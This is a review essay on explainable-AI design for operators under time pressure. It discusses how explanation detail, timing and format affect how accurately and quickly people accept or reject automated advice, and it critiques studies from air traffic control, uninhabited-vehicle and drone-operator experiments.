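Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, holds that people think about distant events in general terms, such as their purpose, and near ones in concrete detail. An event can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because it seems unlikely. McDermott and Folds (2022) used the theory to arrange information for military command systems in six levels. The first level, a main claim with a few key indicators, takes about 10 seconds to absorb. The second adds the main reason and takes about 30 seconds. The third gives the chain of causes and takes about 5 minutes, and the full record takes more than an hour.

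Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, adapted this scheme for air traffic controllers at Alicante in Spain, where arrivals and departures share one runway. Their assistant predicts when each aircraft will land and suggests the order that uses the runway for the least time. They cut the six levels to four and shortened the times.

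| Level | What the controller sees | When | Intended time to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before or during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for it | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data behind the change | During the shift | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

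Controllers always see the aircraft's place in the sequence and open the other levels by pointing or clicking. At busy moments they may need only level 2, which the designers expect them to use most. When two aircraft swap places, the level 2 message shows when the aircraft should use the runway and how far ahead of the other one it will be. This very short contrastive explanation leaves out the cause of the swap, which might be an arriving aircraft changing speed or a departing one starting its engines. A controller who suspects a mistake would have to open level 3, which could take up to a minute.

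The time limits shape this design more than the theory does. According to the theory, the controller will think concretely about an aircraft that is about to land because the event is so near, yet the levels give the least information when the event is nearest. The theory and the levels are compatible only if the short messages are specific, like a runway time and a callsign, rather than general. The times in the table are design targets. Venditti and colleagues had tried the design in early sessions with rough prototypes and planned a test in a realistic simulator.

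The last row of that table is part of a broader proposal to move as much explanation as possible out of the mission and into planning and debriefing. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes explanations by when they arrive. Somebody who must approve a decision needs an explanation that works in a relatively short time. Somebody who watches decisions as they happen needs only the critical information that shows the system is working correctly. Explanations for people who later contest a decision have much looser time limits.

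During planning, the drone's operator would learn what makes it descend, how low it will go, and what commonly causes errors in the mist detector. This is the latent explainability that EASA describes. In the debriefing, she could review the video of each descent and learn which detections were false, which would give her the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for reliable intuition. The debriefing would also expose problems that emerge only over several flights, such as the detector mistaking low sun for mist every morning. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behaviour, reserves retrospective explanation for complex failures that do not show up in a snapshot.

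A briefing can't cover an error that nobody foresaw, and it goes out of date. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) notes that an explanation has to change whenever the system does, whether through learning or a software update. It also predicts that experienced users will want to hide some kinds of explanation, which would save time but could also hide evidence of an error.

### The information bottleneck

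The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for deciding what to leave out. Let X be all the details the system has, Y the thing the person needs to know, and Z the message. The best message is the one that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

The first term, I(Y;Z), is the amount of information the message gives about what the person needs to know. The second, I(X;Z), is the amount of detail in the message, which researchers call its complexity. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The number β sets how much each bit of detail counts against the message.

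Suppose a drone's software distinguishes eight equally likely weather conditions. In four of them the drone can stay at its planned height, and in the other four it has to descend. A message that names the exact condition carries 3 bits of information, and one that says only "visibility good" or "visibility poor" carries 1. Both include the 1 bit the operator needs to know whether the drone has to descend. If β is 0.2, the exact message scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and the simple one scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Sending no message scores 0. If β is 1 or more, no message can score higher than that, because a message can't carry more information about Y than it carries in total.

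The result depends on the choice of Y, and a designer who chooses the wrong Y would get a compact message that omits what the operator needs. Here Y was whether the weather calls for a descent. An operator whose job is to catch errors needs to know whether the software has identified the weather correctly, and "visibility poor" doesn't help her check that.

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments that tested whether the quantities in the formula correspond to what people understand and how hard they find the work. In the first, 51 people planned a route through a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1 to an imaginary agent, to collect as much value as possible. They saw the values on a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. In the "Manhattan" grid, the values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other grid they were random.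 In the second experiment, 47 people did a similar task with coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained.

The researchers also used some unhelpful groupings, such as vertical strips, so that a map could be complex and still contain little information about the values. They measured the information a map lost by its distortion, the average squared error of the best possible guess about the values from that map. Participants ranked features by importance, planned a route, and filled in the NASA-TLX. After exclusions, each experiment had data from 45 people. The table gives Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

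| | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Colours, smooth values | Colours, stepped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and quality of route | −0.68 | −0.63 | Weak, not significant | Weak, not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

People understood less when the map lost more information. Some of this effect is almost automatic, since nobody can correctly rank two squares that the map has merged. The route results are more informative because people had to use the map. They managed this with the grids but not with the colours, where the heat map was separate from the grid used for planning. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the extra step of translating between the two may explain this, along with lucky guesses. For a drone display, this supports putting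 the explanation on the map or video where the operator will act on it.

The evidence on workload is weaker. More complex maps were associated with significantly higher workload only in the random grid. When the researchers pooled the two conditions and allowed for differences between people, the link was significant in both experiments. Complexity therefore probably adds to workload, but the effect was too small or too variable to detect reliably in groups of this size.

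The surveys had no time limit, and people took an average of 19.5 minutes on the grid survey and 28 on the colour survey. A designer could raise β to favour simpler messages when time is short, but the experiments don't show how to convert seconds into a value of β.

### Choosing the moment

An explanation can also come too late for the operator to use, or so early that later events may push it out of her memory. Bairy and Fränzle, in *Efficiently Explained*, built a model that decides whether and when to explain an automated car's action to its passengers. They started from SEEV, a model of where people direct their attention that researchers have applied to pilots. In SEEV, a person is more likely to look at a place if it stands out (salience), if new things often appear there (expectancy) and if it matters (value), and less likely if it is hard to look there (effort).

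Bairy and Fränzle use attention to estimate mental workload, and they count both the effort of processing an explanation and the effort of going without one. An explanation takes effort to process even if the passenger already knows what it says. Without one, a passenger puzzled by an unfamiliar manoeuvre may scan the road for the reason, which also takes effort. They model the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when outcomes are partly random. At each step the car can explain or stay silent, and each choice changes the passenger's likely state at the next step. A computer then works out the strategy with the lowest expected workload. Under this strategy, the car explains an action only when doing so reduces overall workload, and it times the explanation to reduce workload the most.

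Low workload is a reasonable aim for a passenger, who has nothing to decide, but it could be harmful for an operator. If the drone makes a false detection and the operator suspects nothing, silence requires no effort from her, so a strategy that minimises workload would not alert her. A version for operators would also have to account for the errors she fails to catch.

An earlier version of the timing model predicted that people need about 3 seconds to process a simple explanation. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with 17 people who played a computer game in a university shop. A colour word such as "Red" appeared for 2 seconds, and the players then had 9 seconds to steer a figure between three lanes and collect coins of that colour. They reacted in 2.58 seconds on average, and the researchers concluded that this validated the 3-second window.

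The result is consistent with the prediction but is a weak test of it. Everyone saw the cues on the same schedule, so the study can't show that 3 seconds' notice is better than 2 or 6. Three seconds may also have been too short for the slower players, which an average wouldn't show. "Red" is an instruction without a reason, and people would need longer to understand and judge an explanation. In a simpler task in the same study, average times ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up arrow key to 3.16 for the down arrow, which suggests that the controls can matter as much as the words. The workload statistics also look unreliable. Bairy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 with a p-value of 0.0145 and a stronger one, 0.47, with a p-value of 0.0935, which is hard to explain if all 17 people answered both questions.

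### When an explanation repays its delay

When an operator has to act, the delay an explanation causes matters more than the effort it takes. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) treats an explanation as a step a system can include in its plan. The explanation helps the operator act effectively but delays the action. A program calculates the probabilities of different outcomes to work out whether a plan with the explanation does better overall than one without it. The paper's example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic to make it unusable.

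The reasoning comes down to a comparison. If an explanation raises the chance of a correct response from p₀ to p₁, a correct response is worth V, and each second of delay costs c, then an explanation that takes t seconds is worth giving when

(p₁ − p₀)V > ct

The following example simplifies their approach and uses invented numbers. Suppose that stopping the attack correctly is worth 100 units, that the operator gets it right 60% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, and that the site loses 1 unit for every second of delay. The explanation adds 20 units, so it is worth giving if it takes 15 seconds but not if it takes 25. A well-trained operator who is right 78% of the time without an explanation gains only 2 units from one, so even 3 seconds would be too long.

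A companion paper, *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), deals with operators who watch and intervene. It describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost. The cost includes the possibility that the operator makes a bad judgement, which matters because an explanation can persuade her to stop an action that was right. Both approaches need estimates of how much a given explanation would help a given operator. Designers seldom have these estimates, which have to come from experiments with people.

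### Adjusting detail to trust and workload

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, collected data from an online game and used it to build a system that changes its level of detail as it goes along. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. At low transparency, the robot gave its finding and its recommendation. At medium, it added a bar showing how much danger it sensed, and at high, it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

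The time costs allow a rough calculation of how much the images were worth. Gunmen were in half the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following that advice cost 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, and ignoring it and wearing heavy armour cost 7. A player with nothing but the recommendation would have done best to wear heavy armour every time. A player who could read the images perfectly would have brought the average down to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds, a saving of 2.8. After a recommendation of heavy armour, the same calculation gives a saving of only 1.2 seconds. Looking at the images for 2 seconds would therefore pay in one case and not in the other. (The players did not know how often the robot was wrong, so they could not have worked this out.)

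Because trust and workload can't be observed directly, Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to fit a model that treats each as a hidden state, either high or low. They inferred trust from whether people followed the advice and workload from how long they took to answer. They then used the model to estimate how each level of transparency changes these states. High transparency was usually the most likely to reduce high trust, because people who could see the images noticed when the robot was wrong. People with low workload were usually more likely to move to high workload when they were given more detail. But people whose workload was already high returned to low workload more often at medium transparency than at low transparency. The researchers think a bare recommendation left them confused.

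They used the model to calculate which level to show at each moment. A number between 0 and 1 set the importance of correct decisions relative to fast ones. At 0.50, the system never showed the images. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the person seemed very likely to trust the robot, which is when a warning against overreliance is most useful. EASA's guidance seems to allow the opposite approach, giving trusting users less detail.

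They tested these settings on two more groups, of 100 and 97 people. Showing the images every time produced the best decisions and the slowest answers. The adaptive settings fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both measures. At the 0.91 setting, for example, decisions were better than with constant medium transparency, but answers were slower. The method therefore lets a designer choose a balance between speed and accuracy, but it didn't improve both at once.

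There are also doubts about what the model measured. People followed the advice 98% of the time in the high-trust state and rejected it more than 99% of the time in the low-trust state, so "trust" means little more than agreeing with the advice. A slow answer may come from an overloaded person or from a careful one. The researchers also excluded anyone who ever took longer than about 40 seconds, assuming they were not paying attention, but some of them may have been struggling. In the game, the penalty for a slow answer grew gradually, whereas an operator with a veto window loses all chance to veto the decision when the window closes.

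### The "transparency paradox"

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) offers a more ambitious theory of why explanations sometimes help and sometimes harm. It proposes that explanations prompt people to question their own reasoning, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of being in control. When that sense falls below a certain level, people disengage. According to the theory, the best policy is to give people information while they feel in control and withhold it when they are worn out.

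The paper contains no new data from people. It cites other researchers' experiments, including one in which physicians reached 55% performance with explanations of a whole model and 81% or more with explanations of single cases. That experiment compared kinds of explanation, so it can't show what happens when the amount increases. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as finding that performance rises and then falls as the amount of explanation increases, but that experiment mainly tested ways of making people think before they accept advice.

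Everything else comes from equations and simulation. The sense of control drifts up or down at random, with an average trend of 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I², where I is the amount of information. Margondai and Mouloua chose these numbers to fit their reading of earlier research. They then simulated thousands of users and reported that the results confirmed all five of the theory's predictions. The simulated users followed the same equations as the predictions, so the agreement shows that the program matches the mathematics but is not evidence about real users.

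The same caution applies to the comparison of policies. In the simulation, the adaptive policy scored 7.8 for decision quality, against 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none. But the authors had built the model so that quality rises with information and then falls, so an intermediate amount was bound to score best. The paper is also inconsistent about the best amount. Quality peaks at an information level of 2 in its table, but at about 3.5 under its formula, 10I × exp(−0.04I²).

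The theory also deals with much longer periods than a veto window. One unit of time stands for 10 minutes, and simulated users who receive high transparency give up after about 25 minutes on average. This could be relevant to an operator on a long shift. For urgent decisions, the model implies that the system should provide more information as the deadline approaches, which is odd advice. This result is possible because an answer can never be too late in the model. According to the paper, tests with people are under way.

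### A worked trade-off

The effect of a hard deadline is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a system's advice is wrong 20% of the time, that the operator always accepts good advice, and that an answer after the deadline counts as a failure. She succeeds if she answers in time and either accepts good advice or catches bad advice. If c is the share of errors she catches and L is the share of answers that are late, her success rate is

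(1 − L) × (0.8 + 0.2c)

| Explanation | Errors caught | Late answers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 86% |
| Short reason | 60% | 0% | 92% |
| Long explanation | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| Long explanation, more time | 75% | 0% | 95% |

The long explanation helps the operator spot errors, but she does much worse at the job overall because some of her answers come too late. A late answer fails whether the advice was good or bad, so most of the loss comes from good advice that she would have accepted without any explanation. When she has enough time, the long explanation gives the best result. It beats the short reason only if no more than about 3% of answers are late. If the advice were wrong only 2% of the time, that limit would fall to about 0.3%, because there would be fewer errors to catch and just as many good decisions to lose.

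The result changes if the operator has only a veto, so that the action goes ahead when she doesn't answer. Good advice then succeeds even when she is late, and a late answer does harm only when she would have caught an error. She answers in time in three-quarters of the cases and catches three-quarters of the errors in those, or about 56% of all errors. Her success rate is 91%, which makes the long explanation almost as good as the short one. It was 21 points worse when the operator had to approve the action.

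Assuming that she always accepts good advice favors explanations, because a reason that makes her more suspicious will also lead her to reject some good proposals. The short reason is 6 points better than no explanation, but that advantage would disappear if it led her to reject 6 of every 80 good proposals.

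## Experiments that set a deadline for accepting or rejecting advice

The figures in that trade-off were invented. Researchers have measured real ones by giving people a proposal, a time limit and a display that explains the proposal in more or less detail. Much of this work comes from one group at the University of Western Australia, which has used many versions of a single task. This makes the experiments easy to compare, but any peculiarity of the task could affect all of them.

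### The uninhabited-vehicle task

The task comes from IMPACT, a US military project on software that helps one person direct many uninhabited vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants carry out missions with a software agent that offered a preferred plan and a backup, which was sometimes better. As the display added the agent's reasoning and then its uncertainties, participants accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. A second study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), also found that participants made better decisions with more transparency.

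The Australian version reduces the job to one choice at a time. A map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has three scores: how long it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better on all three, and percentages show how much each one matters for the mission. Symbols on the map stand for conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if it is on that vehicle's path.

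The participant has to adjust the scores, work out which vehicle is better on each, and choose the one that wins on the scores with more weight. Here is an invented mission:

| Criterion | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 40% | 32 min | 28 min, plus 10 for a storm on its path | Vehicle 1 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 60 | 45 | Vehicle 2 |
| Fuel | 20% | 20 | 30 | Vehicle 1 |

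Vehicle 1 wins by 60% to 40%. A software aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. It is usually right, but it sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates the condition's effect. If it left out the storm, it would calculate that vehicle 2 is faster and recommend that vehicle. The participant chooses a plan before the time runs out and then learns whether she and the Recommender were right.

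At low transparency, the display shows how the Recommender has weighted the three criteria, which is roughly level 1. High transparency covers all three levels, adding which vehicle the Recommender considers better on each criterion and bar charts of the scores it calculated. A symbol and a number above each bar show any condition the Recommender took into account. In the example, vehicle 2's bar would read 28 minutes, with no storm symbol above it. A participant who compared the chart with the map could find the mistake without redoing the whole calculation. She couldn't reject every plan whose chart contained an error, though, because the experimenters included some missions in which the Recommender made a harmless mistake and still chose the right vehicle.

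### Twelve seconds and twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With the shorter deadline, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

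This last result could look like evidence that explanations stop working when people are in a hurry. It isn't, as some invented percentages of correct decisions show:

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 12 seconds | 74% | 80% | 6 points |

The more transparent display adds 6 points at either deadline, and the shorter deadline takes away 6 points with either display, so display and deadline do not interact. Transparency would offset the time pressure only if it helped more at 12 seconds than at 25. If it added 10 points at 12 seconds, for example, the shorter deadline would take away only 2 points with the more transparent display. The more transparent display is therefore still worth having when an operator has only 12 seconds, and a designer who can give her 25 seconds should still do so.

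An experiment can fairly easily miss an interaction, because the difference between two gains is about twice as uncertain as their average. The gain also can't stay the same at every deadline, because nobody could read the bar charts in 2 seconds.

The 12-second limit put moderate time pressure on participants. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students had up to 25 seconds, and those who saw no confidence ratings took an average of 11.9 seconds to reach a correct decision at low transparency and 10.7 seconds at high transparency. A 12-second limit is close to these averages, so it mainly cuts short slower decisions.

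Those slower decisions may be the ones in which people would have caught an error. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, summarise Tatasciore and Loft's experiment as showing that people detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter deadline. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people more in accepting good advice than in rejecting bad advice. If both accounts are right, transparency helped least with rejecting bad advice, which is where the shorter deadline did the most harm.

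Time pressure can do similar damage when there is no explanation to read. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people gave correct answers 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Most of the additional errors seem to have been missed items, not false alarms. An automated aid did not help overall, since people were right 86.3% of the time with it and 88.3% without it. (In other search tasks, a highly reliable aid has protected people from the effects of a deadline.)

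*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of transparency depended on how reliable the advice was. The 193 participants had up to 60 seconds per mission and received advice from a Recommender that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. People tended to reject too much good advice from the less reliable version, and high transparency removed that tendency. But it did not stop people accepting too much bad advice from the more reliable version, probably because they checked that advice less.

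### Where the gain comes from

In the 2024 experiment, transparency improved one half of the task for the 64 students who saw no confidence ratings, but barely changed the other half.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |

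At these rates, with 75 good recommendations in every 100, people would make about 82 correct decisions with low transparency and 86 or 87 with high transparency. Nearly all of the difference comes from accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. This is a benefit, because rejecting a good plan means sending the worse vehicle, but people who propose explanations as a safeguard against a machine's mistakes usually expect them to help operators reject bad advice.

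In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the students were right 84% of the time and took 14.0 seconds per correct decision. Advice with little explanation therefore saved them about 2 seconds and made them no more accurate, even though they had gained practice by then. They improved on their practice results in both speed and accuracy only when the advice came with a full explanation.

Transparency does not always bring this improvement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier uninhabited-vehicle experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021) in which people given more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad. Bhaskara noted in her 2017 review that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome.

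The other 67 students gained nothing overall from the ratings of the Recommender's confidence. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. On the highly confident missions, they accepted 91% of the good advice and rejected 64% of the bad. About 88% of their decisions were therefore correct, slightly worse than the 90% they would have scored by accepting everything. On the somewhat confident missions, they accepted 87% of the good advice and rejected 74% of the bad, so about 82% of their decisions were correct, compared with 60% if they had accepted everything.

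So if both kinds of error matter equally, the students' checking helped a great deal when the Recommender was less confident and not at all when it was highly confident. They still spent an average of 10.3 seconds on correct decisions in the highly confident missions, compared with 12.0 in the others. An operator with a queue of decisions could have spent more of that time on the doubtful ones. This argument requires accurate confidence ratings, which the experiment had by design. It would fail if a drone confidently reported mist where there was none, or if wrongly accepting a plan did far more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

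In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever they seemed to trust the Recommender too much or too little. The message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve accuracy, but high transparency did.

### Information without a recommendation

A recommendation gives people an answer before they have worked one out, which could discourage them from examining the information beside it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the recommendation and the information independently. Their 142 students had up to 60 seconds for each mission and completed one block with recommendations and one without. One group saw no additional information, the medium-transparency group saw bar charts of the final scores, and the high-transparency group also saw how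 the system had calculated them.

Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and shortened correct decisions from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. People were slightly better at judging whether the system's information was accurate when they had no recommendation (94% versus 93%), which Gegoff and colleagues take as a sign that they examined it more closely. Such a small difference is little reason to withhold a recommendation from someone in a hurry.

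The additional information significantly improved accuracy when people also had a recommendation, but not when they didn't. The direct test for an interaction between the two was not significant, so the benefit of the information could be about the same in both cases, even though the experiment detected it in only one.

The times are more useful. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no additional information, 19.9 with the medium amount and 15.7 with the high amount. The high display was about 4 seconds faster than the medium one, probably because the medium display gave final scores without showing which conditions had gone into them, so anyone who wanted to check had to reconstruct the calculation. The high display put the storm symbol above the bar, where a person could see it or notice its absence. Part of the extra time in the medium and high groups may also come from having to say,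 after choosing a vehicle, whether the information had been accurate, which gave people a reason to check it that an operator might not have.

These averages can hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for participants with higher attention control, the ability to concentrate on what matters and ignore distractions. The two papers may share some participants, because both experiments compared no, medium and high transparency, and Gegoff and colleagues had measured attention control without reporting the results. If the finding holds, a display that improves average accuracy in a test could still fail to help some operators. Practice or a simpler layout might help them, but the experiment did not test either.

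### Risk and choosing how much to see

People can be more careful when mistakes cost more. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty. On high-risk missions they checked more, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload.

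Greater transparency did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but it reduced how often they used the calculator and removed the extra time they otherwise took over risky decisions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and it is one in the sense that participants made equally good decisions with less checking. But the calculator was an independent check, while the display only showed the aid's own account of its reasoning. An operator who relies on the display instead of the calculator is more vulnerable if that account is wrong.

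Operators might use an explanation better if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with two experiments, on 73 and 88 students. The students received advice from a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, they looked at each mission for 6 seconds, chose low or high transparency, and then had 24 seconds to decide. In the second, they had 30 seconds per mission, started with low transparency, and could click to switch to high.

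Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or 41% overall. Being able to choose did not make their decisions more accurate than having a fixed display. They tended to choose high transparency on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9), but chose it about as often on low-risk missions as on high-risk ones. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never selected high transparency and 14% selected it every time.

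These results are a weak test of the idea, because even the fixed high-transparency display did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, and people can't gain much from choosing when to see a display that isn't helping them. The lack of a clear benefit was inconsistent with the group's earlier work, and the group's aggregated analysis of the experiments still favours high transparency. The first experiment also mixed low- and high-transparency missions at random, which may have prevented students from developing a routine for reading the charts.

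For an operator with a deadline, the low rate of requests may matter more than the lack of a gain. These students could get more information immediately with one click, yet they did without it on most missions. A drone operator who has to open a panel while watching a video would probably ask less often. The missions on which she most needs an explanation include those that look easy because the software has missed something.

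### Advice before or after a first judgement

In the uninhabited-vehicle task, the advice usually appears along with the problem. A designer could instead hold it back until the operator has formed her own view. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared such arrangements in two experiments, in which 159 and 316 participants solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. When the advice came first, time pressure made people faster but also more reliant on wrong advice. People who tended to rely too much on the AI used the arrangements differently from those who did not.

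When advice comes first, operators can accept it without solving the problem themselves, and they have more reason to do so when they are in a hurry. This is worthwhile when the AI is likely to be right, as on the missions where the Recommender was highly confident. Withholding the advice until the operator has answered protects her own judgement but delays the help. In the uninhabited-vehicle task, operators took about 14 seconds to solve the problem themselves, so with a 12-second deadline, an operator who had to answer first would typically run out of time before seeing the advice.

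A single time limit also doesn't show which part of the decision suffers. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separates the time for forming a judgement from the time for considering the AI's suggestion. An operator who has watched a drone for several minutes may have only 5 seconds to respond to its proposal, but she already has a view to compare with it. Another operator may have 20 seconds but not have looked at her drone for half an hour. Despite the longer deadline, she may be worse placed to catch a mistake. Her display should probably start by showing her the situation, and the first operator's should show how the proposal differs from what she would expect.

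### The cost of an explanation in seconds

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how much time people spent on the same kind of explanation in different formats. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while the rest also saw which facts about the student had counted for or against it, either highlighted in the data table, shown in a bar chart or described in text.

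For each explanation format, the researchers estimated how many times longer people took to give a final answer than with no explanation. The last column below applies these estimates to a hypothetical operator who takes 3 seconds to consider a recommendation without an explanation.

| Format | Time compared with no explanation | 95% confidence interval | Time if the starting point is 3 seconds |
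|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.4 to 2.6 | 5.6 s |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 2.1 to 4.9 | 9.5 s |
| Text | 4.0 times | 2.7 to 5.9 | 11.9 s |

With a 12-second deadline, the text would leave this operator no time to check anything or press a button. Highlighting would leave about 6 seconds. Highlighting was probably quick because it marked facts people had already read, so they didn't have to find their place in a new display. On a drone operator's screen, the equivalent would be an outline around the patch of mist in the video.

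The estimates are rough. The group without explanations and the highlighting group took part in an earlier round, with a different AI from the one that the chart and text groups used, so some of the differences may have other causes. There was also no deadline, and the figures show how long people chose to spend, which may be less than they needed. In 45% of cases, they spent under 5 seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation as a test of attention, and 87% of those who took the test missed it. (It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on.)

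Overall, people took about half as long to give a final answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first one. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but it gives no protection when the person and the AI have made the same mistake. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions. The AI was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

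Language models can now write explanations as fluent paragraphs, which gives people more to read. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people online to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three-quarters also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

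The narratives made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive styles may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The recorded times understate how long a narrative would delay an operator, because the text appeared word by word and the timer started only when the last word was on the screen. Each word appeared either at once or after a quarter of a second, with an average delay of about 0.06 seconds, so an 80-word narrative would have taken about 5 seconds to appear. Participants could read during those seconds, but an operator would have that much less time to decide. Under the rule that an explanation should justify its delay, a narrative that doesn't improve her decision should be left out.

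### Students, puzzles and trained operators

Nearly all of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they had at most about an hour of training. Trained operators might get more from an explanation because they can read the charts faster, or less because they know the job so well that the charts add nothing.

The second experiment on choosing transparency gives some support to the first possibility. Students completed three blocks of 50 missions. Those with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency in the first block, but in the third they were faster and better at telling good advice from bad. This comparison involved only 58 people, but it suggests that people have to learn how to use an explanation, so short experiments may underestimate its value to someone who uses it every day. Tatasciore and colleagues say their students were still improving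 when the experiment ended.

For the NASA study *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 transport pilots to act as dispatchers on the ground. Under time pressure, the pilots had to find airports for several aircraft that all needed to land. The planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it also gave a risk rating, and in others it gave the rating and explained it.

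The pilots trusted the planner more as it explained more. They checked its recommendations more often when transparency was low or the risk was high, much as the students in Loft and colleagues' experiment did, so this pattern doesn't seem limited to novices. However, the planner was designed to recommend the best option available, even when every airport was risky. The study therefore can't show whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation, and 12 people are too few for firm conclusions.

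Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone operators, participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI that gave no explanation. They felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had advice (69 against 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 against 73). The researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance, but reported no effect of the deadline on how often participants attacked. They also did not report how often participants followed wrong advice, and the morally difficult scenarios had no agreed right answer, so the experiment does not show that the deadline made decisions worse.

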